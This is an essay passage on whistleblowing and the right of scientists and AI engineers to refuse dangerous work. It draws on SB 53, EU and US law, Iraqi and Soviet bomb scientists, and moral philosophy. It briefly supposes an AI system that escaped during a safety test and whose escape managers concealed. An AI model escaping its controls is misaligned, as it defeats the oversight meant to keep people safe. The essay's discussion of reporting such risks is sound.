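California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI transparency law. According to the text on CounselStack, these employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

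SB 53 may not last in its present form. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would override state AI laws.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. The directive comes closer than SB 53 to what the "Right to Warn" signers wanted.

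The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it was still in committee a year later, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

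Classified work has its own channels for reporting concerns. American law already protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell officials such as an inspector general or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger. Similar rules protect employees of other agencies' contractors and grant recipients, which probably include many of the Genesis Mission's university teams. An engineer who tests a model for the Pentagon may therefore have better protection than a colleague who tests the commercial version.

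Under a procedure that Congress created in 1998, staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but she must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

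This procedure can fail when the complaint is about someone powerful. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence took legal advice and withheld it from Congress for weeks. The committees learned of it only because the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in 2020, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 others, including the Pentagon's. The current director of national intelligence also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a complaint about its work could go to one of its leaders.

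### Who remains unprotected

The laws leave out several groups who might know about a dangerous AI system:

- **Contractors at AI companies.** California's legislators removed them from SB 53, as an analysis by the California State Assembly records.
- **Most employees of AI companies.** SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It also applies only to contracts under California law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.
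- **People who report smaller dangers.** A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A flaw that could kill twenty does not qualify.
- **People who object to what a government does with AI.** SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.
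- **Anyone who takes classified information to the press.** American courts do not let a defendant argue that the public benefited. Grassley's bill would not change this, since its purpose is to stop employers from punishing staff.

The engineer with the hidden test failure would commit a crime if she gave her test logs to a newspaper, even after an inspector general and two committees had ignored her. On De George's account, the risk to her would probably release her from any duty to do it. If she thought the danger grave enough to go to the press anyway, the strongest case would be for disclosing only that the system had escaped during a test and that her managers had concealed it. The public does not need the details of how it escaped, which an attacker might use.

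## Refusal under threat in Iraq and the Soviet Union

Hussain al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear chemist, spent more than eleven years as Saddam Hussein's prisoner and refused to build him a bomb. The secret police also locked up his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, who agreed to the same request and went on to lead Iraq's bomb programme. Hardly anyone thinks Shahristani was wrong to refuse, but it is harder to say whether Jafar was wrong to agree, and how severe the punishment for refusing has to be before a scientist no longer has a duty to refuse.

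### Two scientists in Baghdad

In 1979 the two men were friends and senior scientists at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad. In the familiar version, which CNN's *Interview With Hussain al-Shahristani* (2003) repeats, Iraq tortured and imprisoned Shahristani for refusing to work on the bomb. He told it much the same way when he accepted a human rights award, according to IBBC's *Shahristani Honoured At Top Freedoms Awards Ceremony* (2012). He dated his choice to December 1979 and said it led to "11 years and 3 months in prison".

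Coll (2024) puts the events in a different order in *The Achilles Trap*. The police arrested Shahristani on 4 December 1979 because he knew activists in the Dawa Party, an underground Shia movement. They hung him from a hook, beat him and gave him electric shocks for 22 days. They offered to free him if he would accuse Jafar of helping foreign agents sabotage reactor parts in France, but he refused, and a court sentenced him to life in prison.

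About seven months after Shahristani's arrest, Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam's half-brother and intelligence chief, asked him to help build a bomb. By then the police had moved Shahristani to a comfortable house with a cook. Barzan told him that a person unwilling to serve his country did not deserve to be alive. Shahristani agreed that people should serve their country, but said that a bomb might not serve it. He privately expected Saddam to use any new weapon on Iraqis first. Barzan tried again the following summer, then sent him back to Abu Ghraib prison and solitary confinement. Shahristani escaped in a security police car during the air raids of 1991.

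Shahristani may have objected even before his arrest. He told Fisk (1997), in *Iraq's chamber of horrors*, that when Saddam ordered work on nuclear weapons in 1979, he protested that it would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he also linked his arrest to his complaints about the persecution of Shia Muslims. If Coll's order of events is right, Shahristani already knew what prison was like when he turned down a way out of it.

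Jafar wrote to Saddam twice to ask for the release of his friend Shahristani, which is probably why intelligence officers arrested Jafar in January 1980. Times Higher Education quoted a former colleague, Khidhir Hamza, as insisting that Jafar agreed to work on weapons only after being tortured. According to Coll, Jafar could hear other prisoners wailing, but nobody beat him. When Barzan asked him for a bomb in June 1980, Jafar said he had no experience in the field, then decided to cooperate. The police moved him to a house by the Tigris, where he began by reading a book on separating uranium isotopes.

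In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Jafar was furious and promised himself he would help create a new nuclear programme. That September, after 21 months in detention, he met Saddam, who told him that Iraq must have a nuclear weapon. "I'll try my best, sir," Jafar replied. The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme before it produced a bomb.

Both scientists remembered Barzan asking for a bomb a year before the Israeli attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for the programme. Jafar's memoir dates the quest for nuclear weapons from the attack, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). That date makes the programme look more defensive than it was, although serious work did begin after the attack.

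### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa, the Soviet physicist who had invited Niels Bohr to Moscow, also has a reputation for refusing to work on the bomb. Kozhevnikov (1991) notes that Western colleagues once thought Kapitsa was responsible for the Soviet bomb, while later reports said he had been disgraced for refusing to work on it. Neither account is fully accurate.

Kapitsa joined the committee in charge of the bomb in August 1945. That autumn he sent Stalin two letters complaining about its chairman, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought the country should look for a cheaper method instead of copying the Americans. He asked to leave the committee, but he did not tell Stalin that building the bomb was wrong.

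Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December. In notes from a meeting with Stalin the next month, Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the scientific work, recorded misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other physicists were working for the good of the motherland. In 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute as well. His son told PBS that both dismissals resulted from the trouble with Beria. Kapitsa set up a laboratory at his country house and got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin and Beria were dead.

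Kapitsa's stated reasons therefore do not amount to conscientious refusal. He may have had a moral objection that he kept to himself, since telling Stalin that the bomb was wrong would have been even more dangerous than calling Beria incompetent. A scientist in a dictatorship can reasonably use a safer complaint to get out of the work. But her colleagues then never learn that she had a moral objection, as Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos never learned of his.

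### Required, admirable or excusable

There are three common verdicts on people who face such a choice:

- **Refusal was required.** Anyone who took part acted wrongly.
- **Refusal was admirable but beyond duty.** Anyone who took part did nothing wrong, though a hero would have refused.
- **Taking part was wrong but excusable.** The scientist ought to have refused, but others should blame her little or not at all for giving in.

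The last two contradict each other, although they sound alike. If refusing was more than duty required, Jafar needs no excuse for agreeing, because only someone who has done something wrong can have an excuse.

Duress, a serious threat that makes someone act, usually counts as an excuse, but courts are reluctant to accept it for killing. In 1997 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled on Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had shot prisoners near Srebrenica and said he had been told to shoot or be killed with them. The judges held, by three votes to two, that duress could not fully excuse killing innocent people but could reduce the punishment, and he received five years in prison. A bomb designer is further from any killing than Erdemović was, because other people decide whether to use the weapon, so duress should excuse her more.

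In the summer of 1980, Jafar had a good excuse in duress. He had spent months in the cells of a police force that tortured people, and he did not know when he would get out. A year later the threat remained, but he had also come to want the bomb himself. Duress excuses someone who acts because of a threat, and the threat was no longer his only reason. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, he now shared the purpose he was contributing to.

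Jafar could say in his defence that it is hard to judge freely in captivity. The first premise of his version of the rival-threat argument was also true, since Israel already had nuclear weapons and had just bombed his country. But the argument also requires that a bomb in Saddam's hands would make things better. Saddam had invaded Iran the previous September, and Jafar had heard for himself how the regime treated prisoners. Shahristani said in his award speech that weapons of mass destruction encourage rulers "to be more aggressive", which was a reasonable fear about Saddam.

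### How much a person must give up

Whether Shahristani did his duty or more than his duty depends on how demanding morality is. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He was writing about famine relief, but the principle is general and sets almost no limit on what morality can demand. It implies that a scientist must go to prison if doing so would stop a dictator from destroying a city.

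Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), allowed people to give extra weight to their own lives. If *M* is the extra weight, a scientist has to make a sacrifice only when

harm prevented > *M* × her own loss

Suppose that torture and a long imprisonment are as bad for her as death, that *M* is 100, and that the dictator's bomb would kill 100,000 people. If her refusal lowers the chance of the bomb by one percentage point, it saves 1,000 lives on average. That is more than *M*, so she must refuse. If it lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves ten, and she may give in. Singer would require her to refuse in both cases. Nobody knows the right value of *M*, but whatever it is, the more difference she can make, the stronger her duty to refuse.

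By this test, Jafar, who agreed, had a stronger duty to refuse than Shahristani, who refused. A scientist at Iraq's atomic energy commission thought Jafar was the most likely "Oppenheimer of Iraq". Shahristani's specialities had little to do with bombs, and the programme ran for a decade without him. His refusal probably made little difference, so it would go beyond his duty.

Shelly Kagan objected that Scheffler's allowance permits too much. If people may give their own interests a hundred times the weight of others' interests, it seems they may also cause harm for their own benefit, such as by killing a relative for an inheritance. Most people think the duty not to harm others is far stricter than the duty to help them. A scientist who designs a tyrant's bomb is helping to cause harm, so she cannot rely on an allowance that is plausible only for people who fail to prevent it. The threat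 of prison may excuse her, but it does not easily make the work permissible. The allowance better suits someone with a more distant role, such as a technician who maintains the laboratory's computers.

Liam Murphy was more concerned with fairness. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argued that people who do their part should not have to make up for those who don't, so a person must give up only as much as she would if everyone did their share. If every scientist at Tuwaitha had refused, Saddam could hardly have jailed them all without losing his civilian nuclear programme too. Each might have lost little more than a job, far less than the eleven years Shahristani spent in prison. Murphy applied his limit only to the duty to help others, so it does not permit anyone to build the bomb either.

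The table applies the three views to a scientist whose refusal might help prevent a disaster. The salary is what she would earn in a better-paid job on the project.

| | Prison | Loss of a visa | Loss of a high salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Must accept it if refusing would prevent a greater harm | Must accept it on the same condition | Must accept it, even for a fairly small benefit to others |
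| Scheffler | May avoid it unless her refusal makes a large difference | Depends on the life she would go back to | Must accept it unless her refusal makes hardly any difference |
| Murphy | Need not accept it if a joint refusal would have kept everyone out of prison | Need not accept it if a joint refusal would have saved her job | Must accept it, since she would forgo the pay even if everyone refused |

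Refusal can also harm a scientist's family, who did not choose it. Armed officers moved into Shahristani's house with his wife, Berniece, and their children. Fisk reports that when she took the children to the prison on an execution day, their son asked whether one of the waiting coffins was for his father. A parent may give great weight to his family's suffering, and it would be a better reason for giving in than fear for himself. Jafar had sent his two sons to school in England before his arrest, so he had less reason to fear for them.

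### Whether global stakes raise the limit

A person who gives up her life might prevent almost any amount of harm. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people and an engineer's refusal would reduce its probability by one in a million. Her refusal would save 8,000 lives on average. If *M* is 100, that is eighty times the number at which Scheffler's test would require her to give up her own life. Global stakes can therefore greatly increase the sacrifice the test can require.

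But the one in a million is a guess. If an equally good engineer takes her place, the true figure may be zero, and if her replacement is more careless, refusing could increase the danger. Recruiters can also appeal to the same eight billion people, by saying that a rival's AI would kill them. If large stakes removed every limit, anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could demand anything of her. The stakes should increase what she is willing to give up only as far as she has evidence that refusing would help.

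A person's duty also depends on who else could act. If two people could both reduce the danger, the one who would lose less by doing so has the stronger duty. The head of an AI company can cancel a project and remain rich, while an engineer in a police state might go to prison for leaving one.

### Slow and minimal work

Lev Landau, who led the theory group at Kapitsa's institute, did the bomb calculations the state assigned him but tried to avoid taking on more. The secret police had jailed him for a year in 1938, until Kapitsa vouched for him, and he was Jewish at a time of growing official antisemitism. After Stalin died in 1953, he told a colleague that he was no longer afraid and would stop. A KGB report in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) lists anti-Soviet remarks he had made since 1947, so he can hardly have been working out of loyalty. He was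 such a good physicist that even this limited work was a large enough contribution to earn him state prizes.

It is also very hard to prove afterwards that someone worked slowly on purpose. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded captured German physicists discussing the news from Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed to build a bomb because, on principle, they hadn't wanted to. Otto Hahn said he did not believe it.

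Someone who cannot safely leave may deceive the people who are forcing her to work, and doing little for them is better than doing a lot. Someone who can resign has less excuse for the deception. In AI, whether to hold back also depends on the task. If she is slow to improve a model, the project may only take longer, but if she tests its safety half-heartedly, a dangerous system may pass. She should do the safety testing properly or leave it to someone who will.

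### The price of refusing today

Most AI researchers risk much less than Shahristani did. In China, the reported measures restrict travel, and no researcher is known to have gone to prison for declining AI work. But a scientist who needs the state's permission to go abroad has lost one of the safest ways to refuse. She also can't easily find out what else might happen to her if she refused. Even if nobody threatens her openly, a reasonable fear of punishment can partly excuse her for staying.

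In the United States, a foreign engineer on a common type of work visa usually has 60 days to find another employer after losing her job. If she has to leave, a Canadian might find a good job in Toronto, an Iranian dissident might go to prison, and a Chinese researcher might again face the travel controls. How far the threat of having to leave excuses her for not refusing the work should depend on what she would face afterward.

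Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing OpenAI shares worth a great deal of money. But losing that much is a weak excuse for taking part in something gravely wrong if the person would still be comfortable without it. Shares that an employee would receive only by staying are an even weaker excuse, because they are partly payment for the work she objects to.

In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) studied how computer science students in Canada and the United States weigh such costs. They recruited 129 people through university departments and online forums, and based most of their figures on the 90 who were in their final year or had recently graduated. They asked participants where they had applied and what worried them, then about any conflict between the two.

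Respondents ranked pay highest of six reasons for choosing a job, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Forty-eight per cent had no concern about the military using their labour, while 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Among respondents who had a concern and had applied to a company connected with it, only 55 per cent said learning the details made them less likely to apply. Many argued that the company would hire someone else.

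The sample is small and Abdalla and colleagues do not consider it representative, but the students' explanations are still informative. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Canadians more often said they were desperate for a job, and Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. Fear of homelessness can excuse a good deal more than the wish for a famous name on a CV, though that wish is understandable in a 22-year-old.

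Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry and published the results in 2020. About two-fifths felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, about as many were neutral, and roughly a quarter felt negative. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects, and discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work was a leading reason to decline. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the 2026 dispute over all-lawful-use terms.

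Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He concluded that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but that its contracting rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Executives put off by those rules can wait for better terms, while an engineer who objects to the purpose of the work may have to give up her job.

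Students who object to military work may also underestimate how many others agree with them. In the 2026 survey, 30 per cent were concerned about it themselves, but only 17 per cent thought their field as a whole was. Someone who expects to refuse alone also expects to face the consequences alone. If the objectors knew how many they were, they could refuse together and would be harder to replace.

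## The German drug researchers and the legal right to refuse

In a democracy, a scientist who refuses to work on a weapon is unlikely to go to prison, but she may well lose her job. That risk depends largely on where she works. German employees have an unusually strong right to refuse work on grounds of conscience, partly because doctors at a drug company refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug.

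### A drug for cancer patients and soldiers

The doctors worked in research at Beecham-Wülfing, the German branch of a British drug company. The company wanted them to work on a substance that suppresses vomiting. Its obvious use was for cancer patients, who often vomit after chemotherapy or radiation treatment. But according to an internal company paper, the market would be considerably larger if the substance also worked against radiation sickness after a nuclear war. The doctors concluded that armies would use it to keep soldiers fighting after a dose of radiation that would otherwise disable them, and that a nuclear war might then seem easier to fight. They refused to work on it, and the company dismissed them.

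Many people would think the doctors were mistaken, because the drug was very likely to help cancer patients, while its use in a nuclear war was speculative and depended on other people starting one. The company said it was developing a medicine for the sick, and the regional labour court in Düsseldorf agreed with the company. On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, overturned that ruling. Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, classed the judgment under conscience and protection against dismissal.

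The federal judges held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience, and that the conflict can be real even if most people would not share it. The judges did not decide whether the doctors were right about the drug.

### How a court tests a conflict of conscience

German courts still use this approach. In May 2026 the Munich labour court applied it to a driver who had refused to drive a tram painted in army camouflage, with a recruiting slogan on the side. In Arbeitsgericht München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), a decision of conscience is a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person feels bound by in a particular situation and could not act against without serious distress. The test has three steps:

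1. The employee must show that she has a concrete and serious conflict, and make clear exactly which of her duties it affects.
2. The judges decide whether the conflict is genuine. They do not assess whether her moral view is sensible or important.
3. They weigh her freedom of conscience against the employer's freedom to run its business. They consider how badly the work conflicts with her conscience, how often she would have to do it, and the fact that she accepted some limits on her freedom when she signed the contract.

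The third step comes from the 1989 judgment, in which the federal judges also considered whether the employee should have expected the conflict when she took the job, whether the company needed her in particular for the work, and whether it would face many more refusals. An engineer who joins a missile manufacturer and then objects to missiles would therefore have a weak case, while one hired to train models for biology and then moved to a targeting system would have a much better one.

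The tram driver passed the first two steps. He had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993, and he and two colleagues had written to the managers about the tram four months before he first had to drive it. He lost at the third step because the judges thought driving a tram with an advertisement on it was at the edge of a pacifist's objection, far from the core issue of bearing arms. His employer had also assigned him the tram only once in 21 months. Changing the rota for him alone would have been reasonable, but the court thought the company would then have to do the same for any of its roughly 5,000 employees who objected to an advertisement. The driver's appeal is pending.

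The court's worry about the other employees was rather speculative, since only three drivers had objected to the tram. But its other reasons would help an AI engineer whose employer put her on a targeting system, because she would work on it every day and be much closer to the killing than the driver was. A chip engineer whose parts occasionally went to an army would be in a position more like the driver's. German judges thus use something similar to Lepora and Goodin's idea of closeness to the wrong, but to measure the burden on an employee's conscience rather than how much she is to blame.

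### Other work or dismissal

An employee can lose her job even if a court accepts her objection of conscience. GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* describes the case of a Muslim shop assistant who refused in February 2008 to work in the drinks section of a department store because his religion forbade him to help distribute alcohol. The Federal Labour Court held that such a refusal may not be a culpable breach of duty, so the employer cannot treat it as misconduct (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2011). However, the employer may still dismiss the employee if it cannot give him other useful work without major difficulty.

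The 1989 judgment established an important right, but it too left the outcome uncertain for the doctors and did not give them their jobs back. The federal judges returned the case to the court in Düsseldorf, which had to reconsider whether the dismissal was justified, including whether the company had other work for them.

The right is therefore most useful at a large employer with varied work. A drug company can move a researcher to another drug, and a big AI company might move an engineer from military customers to hospital customers. A start-up that makes only software for drones has no other work for her. Even a large company would struggle to find her other work if she objected to any military use of its main model, because almost every team contributes to that model. An employer with no other work for her could accept that she was sincere and still dismiss her.

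Judges can also reject the claim altogether. A complaint to the European Court of Human Rights concerned a man who had refused, for reasons of conscience, to assess a woman he might later have to work with. The German courts upheld his dismissal, reasoning that no conflict would have followed whichever way he decided. In October 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court found that these courts had not violated his freedom of conscience.

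Even German soldiers have some protection. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on an army software project because he feared it would support the American-led war in Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him. Hebeler, in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, calls this the first decision to accept that an order may not bind a soldier if carrying it out would violate his freedom of conscience. Pfaff was not a pacifist, and the work he refused was close to an AI engineer's.

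### The United States

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason, and they can leave just as freely. In many states, courts make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980) is the best-known attempt by a researcher to use that exception.

Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed medical research at Ortho in New Jersey, objected to testing a liquid diarrhoea medicine on children and old people because it contained a lot of saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. Her whole team had doubts at first, but the others eventually agreed to continue. Ortho took Pierce off the project. She resigned after learning that she would be demoted, then sued the company for wrongful dismissal.

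The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy. Such a mandate could come from a law, a regulation, a court decision or, in some cases, a professional code of ethics. But Pierce lost, because the judges thought the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid the research, and because Ortho could not give the drug to people without the government's permission. They warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project went ahead.

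In giving that warning, the judges confused a right to stop the project with a right to refuse to work on it. If Pierce had claimed a right to stop the project, they would have been correct to reject it. But a right to refuse the work herself would have left Ortho free to continue with willing colleagues. German courts handle such refusals by asking what other work the employee could do. An AI engineer who relied on *Pierce* would face a further difficulty because, unlike a doctor, she has no licensing body that requires her to follow a code of ethics.

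She would have a stronger case if her objection were religious. Federal law requires most employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business. It treats moral convictions as religious if a person holds them as strongly as religious beliefs, but it does not protect political opinions.

A religious objector who resigns may at least be able to claim unemployment benefit. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, quit after his employer closed the foundry where he worked and moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The state refused him benefits, but in 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Although Thomas had said he would be willing to make steel that might end up in a tank, and a fellow Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with making the turrets, the Court said it was not for judges to call the line he had drawn unreasonable.

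Conscientious objector status would not help her, because it applies to military service and not civilian jobs. A drafted man can avoid combat, or the armed forces altogether, if he opposes all wars on religious or moral grounds. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to exempt men who objected only to the war in Vietnam.

### Objections that depend on evidence

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate against people for their religion or philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a manager said he had lost his job because of his convictions about climate change, and an appeal tribunal set out what counts as a philosophical belief. The belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty part of human life, and deserve respect in a democratic society. It must also be a belief rather than an opinion based on the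 information currently available.

Pacifism would probably qualify. An employer can still insist on the work if requiring everyone to do it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, so a pacifist at a company with one military customer would have a better case than a pacifist at an arms manufacturer.

The requirement about opinions is a problem for many AI researchers. An engineer might gladly help defend her country but think that China is not racing to superintelligence, or that her project's safety tests are inadequate. A tribunal might call either view an opinion, because she ought to give it up if the evidence changes. *RS OGH 1991/2/27 9ObA31/91* (1991), a ruling by Austria's supreme court (Oberster Gerichtshof), makes a similar distinction. The judges said that if employees may refuse work for reasons of conscience at all, their reasons must be inescapable commands that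 grip the whole personality, not just personal views about politics and social justice.

Under these rules, a pacifist who would refuse regardless of the facts oddly has better protection than someone like Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos because the facts changed. The judges' distinction is understandable, because a lifelong conviction is easier to tell from a convenient excuse, and a court cannot settle every disagreement about foreign policy. But it gives the least protection to people who pay attention to evidence. The German definition is better in this respect because it covers a decision that someone feels bound by "in a particular situation", which allowed Pfaff to object to one war.

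### What a government can compel

An American official who wanted a particular engineer's work would find it easier to compel her employer than to compel her. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first, but it excludes "contracts of employment". So the government could require an AI company to deliver a system, and the company could tell the engineer to work on it or lose her job, but neither could make her stay. If enough of her colleagues left with her, the company might be unable to fill the order.

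The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery, also bans involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down state laws that in effect made it a crime to quit a job while in debt to the employer. But the court held in 1918 that the ban does not cover the military draft.

Congress has come close to drafting civilian workers. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. In early 1945 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the government keep men in essential jobs or direct them into new ones. The Senate rejected the final version that April, when Germany was almost beaten. In May 1946 President Truman asked for power to draft striking railway workers into the army. The House approved the request by 306 votes to 13, but the Senate did not. The House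 votes suggest that an engineer should not rely on Congress to refuse such powers in a severe crisis.

A government can also compel scientists more simply, by putting them in the military. During the war the army assigned soldiers with technical training, including the spy Theodore Hall, to the Manhattan Project through its Special Engineer Detachment. Soldiers cannot resign and can go to prison for disobeying an order. The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973 and would need a new law to start again. In 2003 officials at the agency that would run a draft discussed extending it to people with scarce skills such as computing, but the government never adopted the idea.

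European governments have wider powers over civilians in wartime. Britain directed people into essential jobs during the Second World War and stopped many of them from leaving. Germany is the country where it is safest to refuse a manager, and its constitution forbids forced labour in normal times. But once parliament has declared a state of defence, the authorities can assign men of military age to civilian jobs that serve the country's defence, and a law can restrict the freedom to quit.

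Objecting to military service does not necessarily free someone from civilian duties either. Law and Pluralism's *X v. Federal Republic of Germany* describes a Jehovah's Witness whom a German court sentenced to four months in prison for refusing the civilian service that replaced military service. In 1977 the European Commission of Human Rights found that freedom of conscience gave him no right to an exemption. Later judgments have overruled that decision, beginning with *Bayatyan v. Armenia* in 2011.

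In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. People disagree about how far this reaches. The law contains no exception for conscience, and an engineer would have little chance of challenging a request in court, though it does not create a general duty to do whatever research an official asks for. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further by letting the state, once it has ordered mobilisation, require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to support military operations. A few groups are exempt, such as people who care for young children in nurseries.

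In ordinary times a Chinese employee can resign with 30 days' notice. But if she has handled state secrets, the authorities restrict for a period which jobs she can take and whether she can travel abroad.

### A conscience clause for AI researchers

UNESCO's Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, which member states adopted in November 2017, already recognises a right to refuse. It gives researchers a right to withdraw "if their conscience so dictates" from research that undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or that is "dual use", meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The 1974 version mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort.

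The recommendation is not binding. Governments do not ratify it as they would a treaty, and UNESCO can only ask them to apply it and report on what they have done. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. An American employee whose manager ignored the recommendation could quote it but not enforce it.

A legislature could turn it into a conscience clause, a law that lets people refuse certain work without punishment. Many American states have such clauses for doctors, nurses and pharmacists who object to abortion or contraception. A federal provision from 1974 also lets people refuse to assist with any part of a research activity funded by the federal health department if it would be contrary to their religious beliefs or moral convictions. Courts have generally not let individuals sue under it, so people who object have to complain to the department. Still,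 a biologist with a grant from the National Institutes of Health has a right on paper that an AI researcher with a grant from the Department of Energy lacks.

The oldest objection to such rights is that nobody could run a country or a company if everyone obeyed only their own conscience. Witschen, in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit*, replies that people are unlikely to abuse the right when they stand to lose something by using it, and that some convictions are so unusual that few others will ever share them. He adds that German courts have seldom had to apply freedom of conscience outside cases about military service. This is reassuring, but people may also seldom use the right because they do not know about it or do not trust it.

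Witschen also discusses the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that freedom of conscience served to keep society running smoothly, since people who have alternatives seldom need to defy anyone. Witschen dislikes this view because it values the system above the person, but it is a good argument to put to an employer. Moving an unhappy engineer to another team is usually cheaper than fighting her in court or losing her to a competitor.

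A clause might also help managers and officials learn about dangers, because a researcher who can safely explain her refusal has less reason to leave quietly, as Rotblat did. In *Zivilcourage am Arbeitsplatz*, Deiseroth (2004) argues that outsiders can rarely discover the risks of a new technology without help, because the people who produce the evidence work inside the project. He therefore counts refusing to work on a project as whistleblowing when the refusal reveals a serious danger. Employers usually object that whistleblowers break their contracts, destroy trust, disturb the workplace and give away secrets. The objection about secrets hardly applies to someone who explains her refusal only to her manager.

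The arguments against a clause are more serious in AI than in most fields. If the most scrupulous engineers can easily leave a dangerous project, the people who remain will be less likely to notice what is wrong with it. It is also unclear which work on a general-purpose model an objector should refuse. Small companies could lose the only person who understands part of a system. And some employees would claim a moral objection to avoid dull work, although the German rule that they must prove a serious conflict would discourage this.

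Supporters of a national AI project could add that voters and their representatives should decide its aims. Exempting one engineer leaves that decision in place, because the government can hire somebody else. Exemptions would begin to work like a veto only if so many people refused that the project could not continue. Even then, the government could offer better pay or try to persuade them, as it must already do with people who decline to join.

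A clause modelled on German law would be worth having. It should require an employer to look for other work before dismissing an objector, and it should cover objections that depend on evidence as well as lifelong convictions. It should not let anyone abandon safety-critical work before a replacement can take over. The clause would make it easier for scrupulous engineers to leave a project, which is a real drawback, but they can already resign, and one who moves to another team can still answer questions and raise concerns. The clause would do little for someone who objects on grounds of conscience to her employer's main product.

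### What she risks in each country

A right to refuse would not protect a researcher's security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board hearing a worker's appeal against dismissal could not review the decision to deny him one. Refusing a task is not in itself a reason to revoke a clearance, but someone who no longer does classified work usually loses access to classified information. A foreign researcher's permission to stay in the country often depends on her job too, so the same law can protect her much less than it protects a citizen.

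The table shows how the law treats a civilian AI researcher who refuses a lawful task for reasons of conscience.

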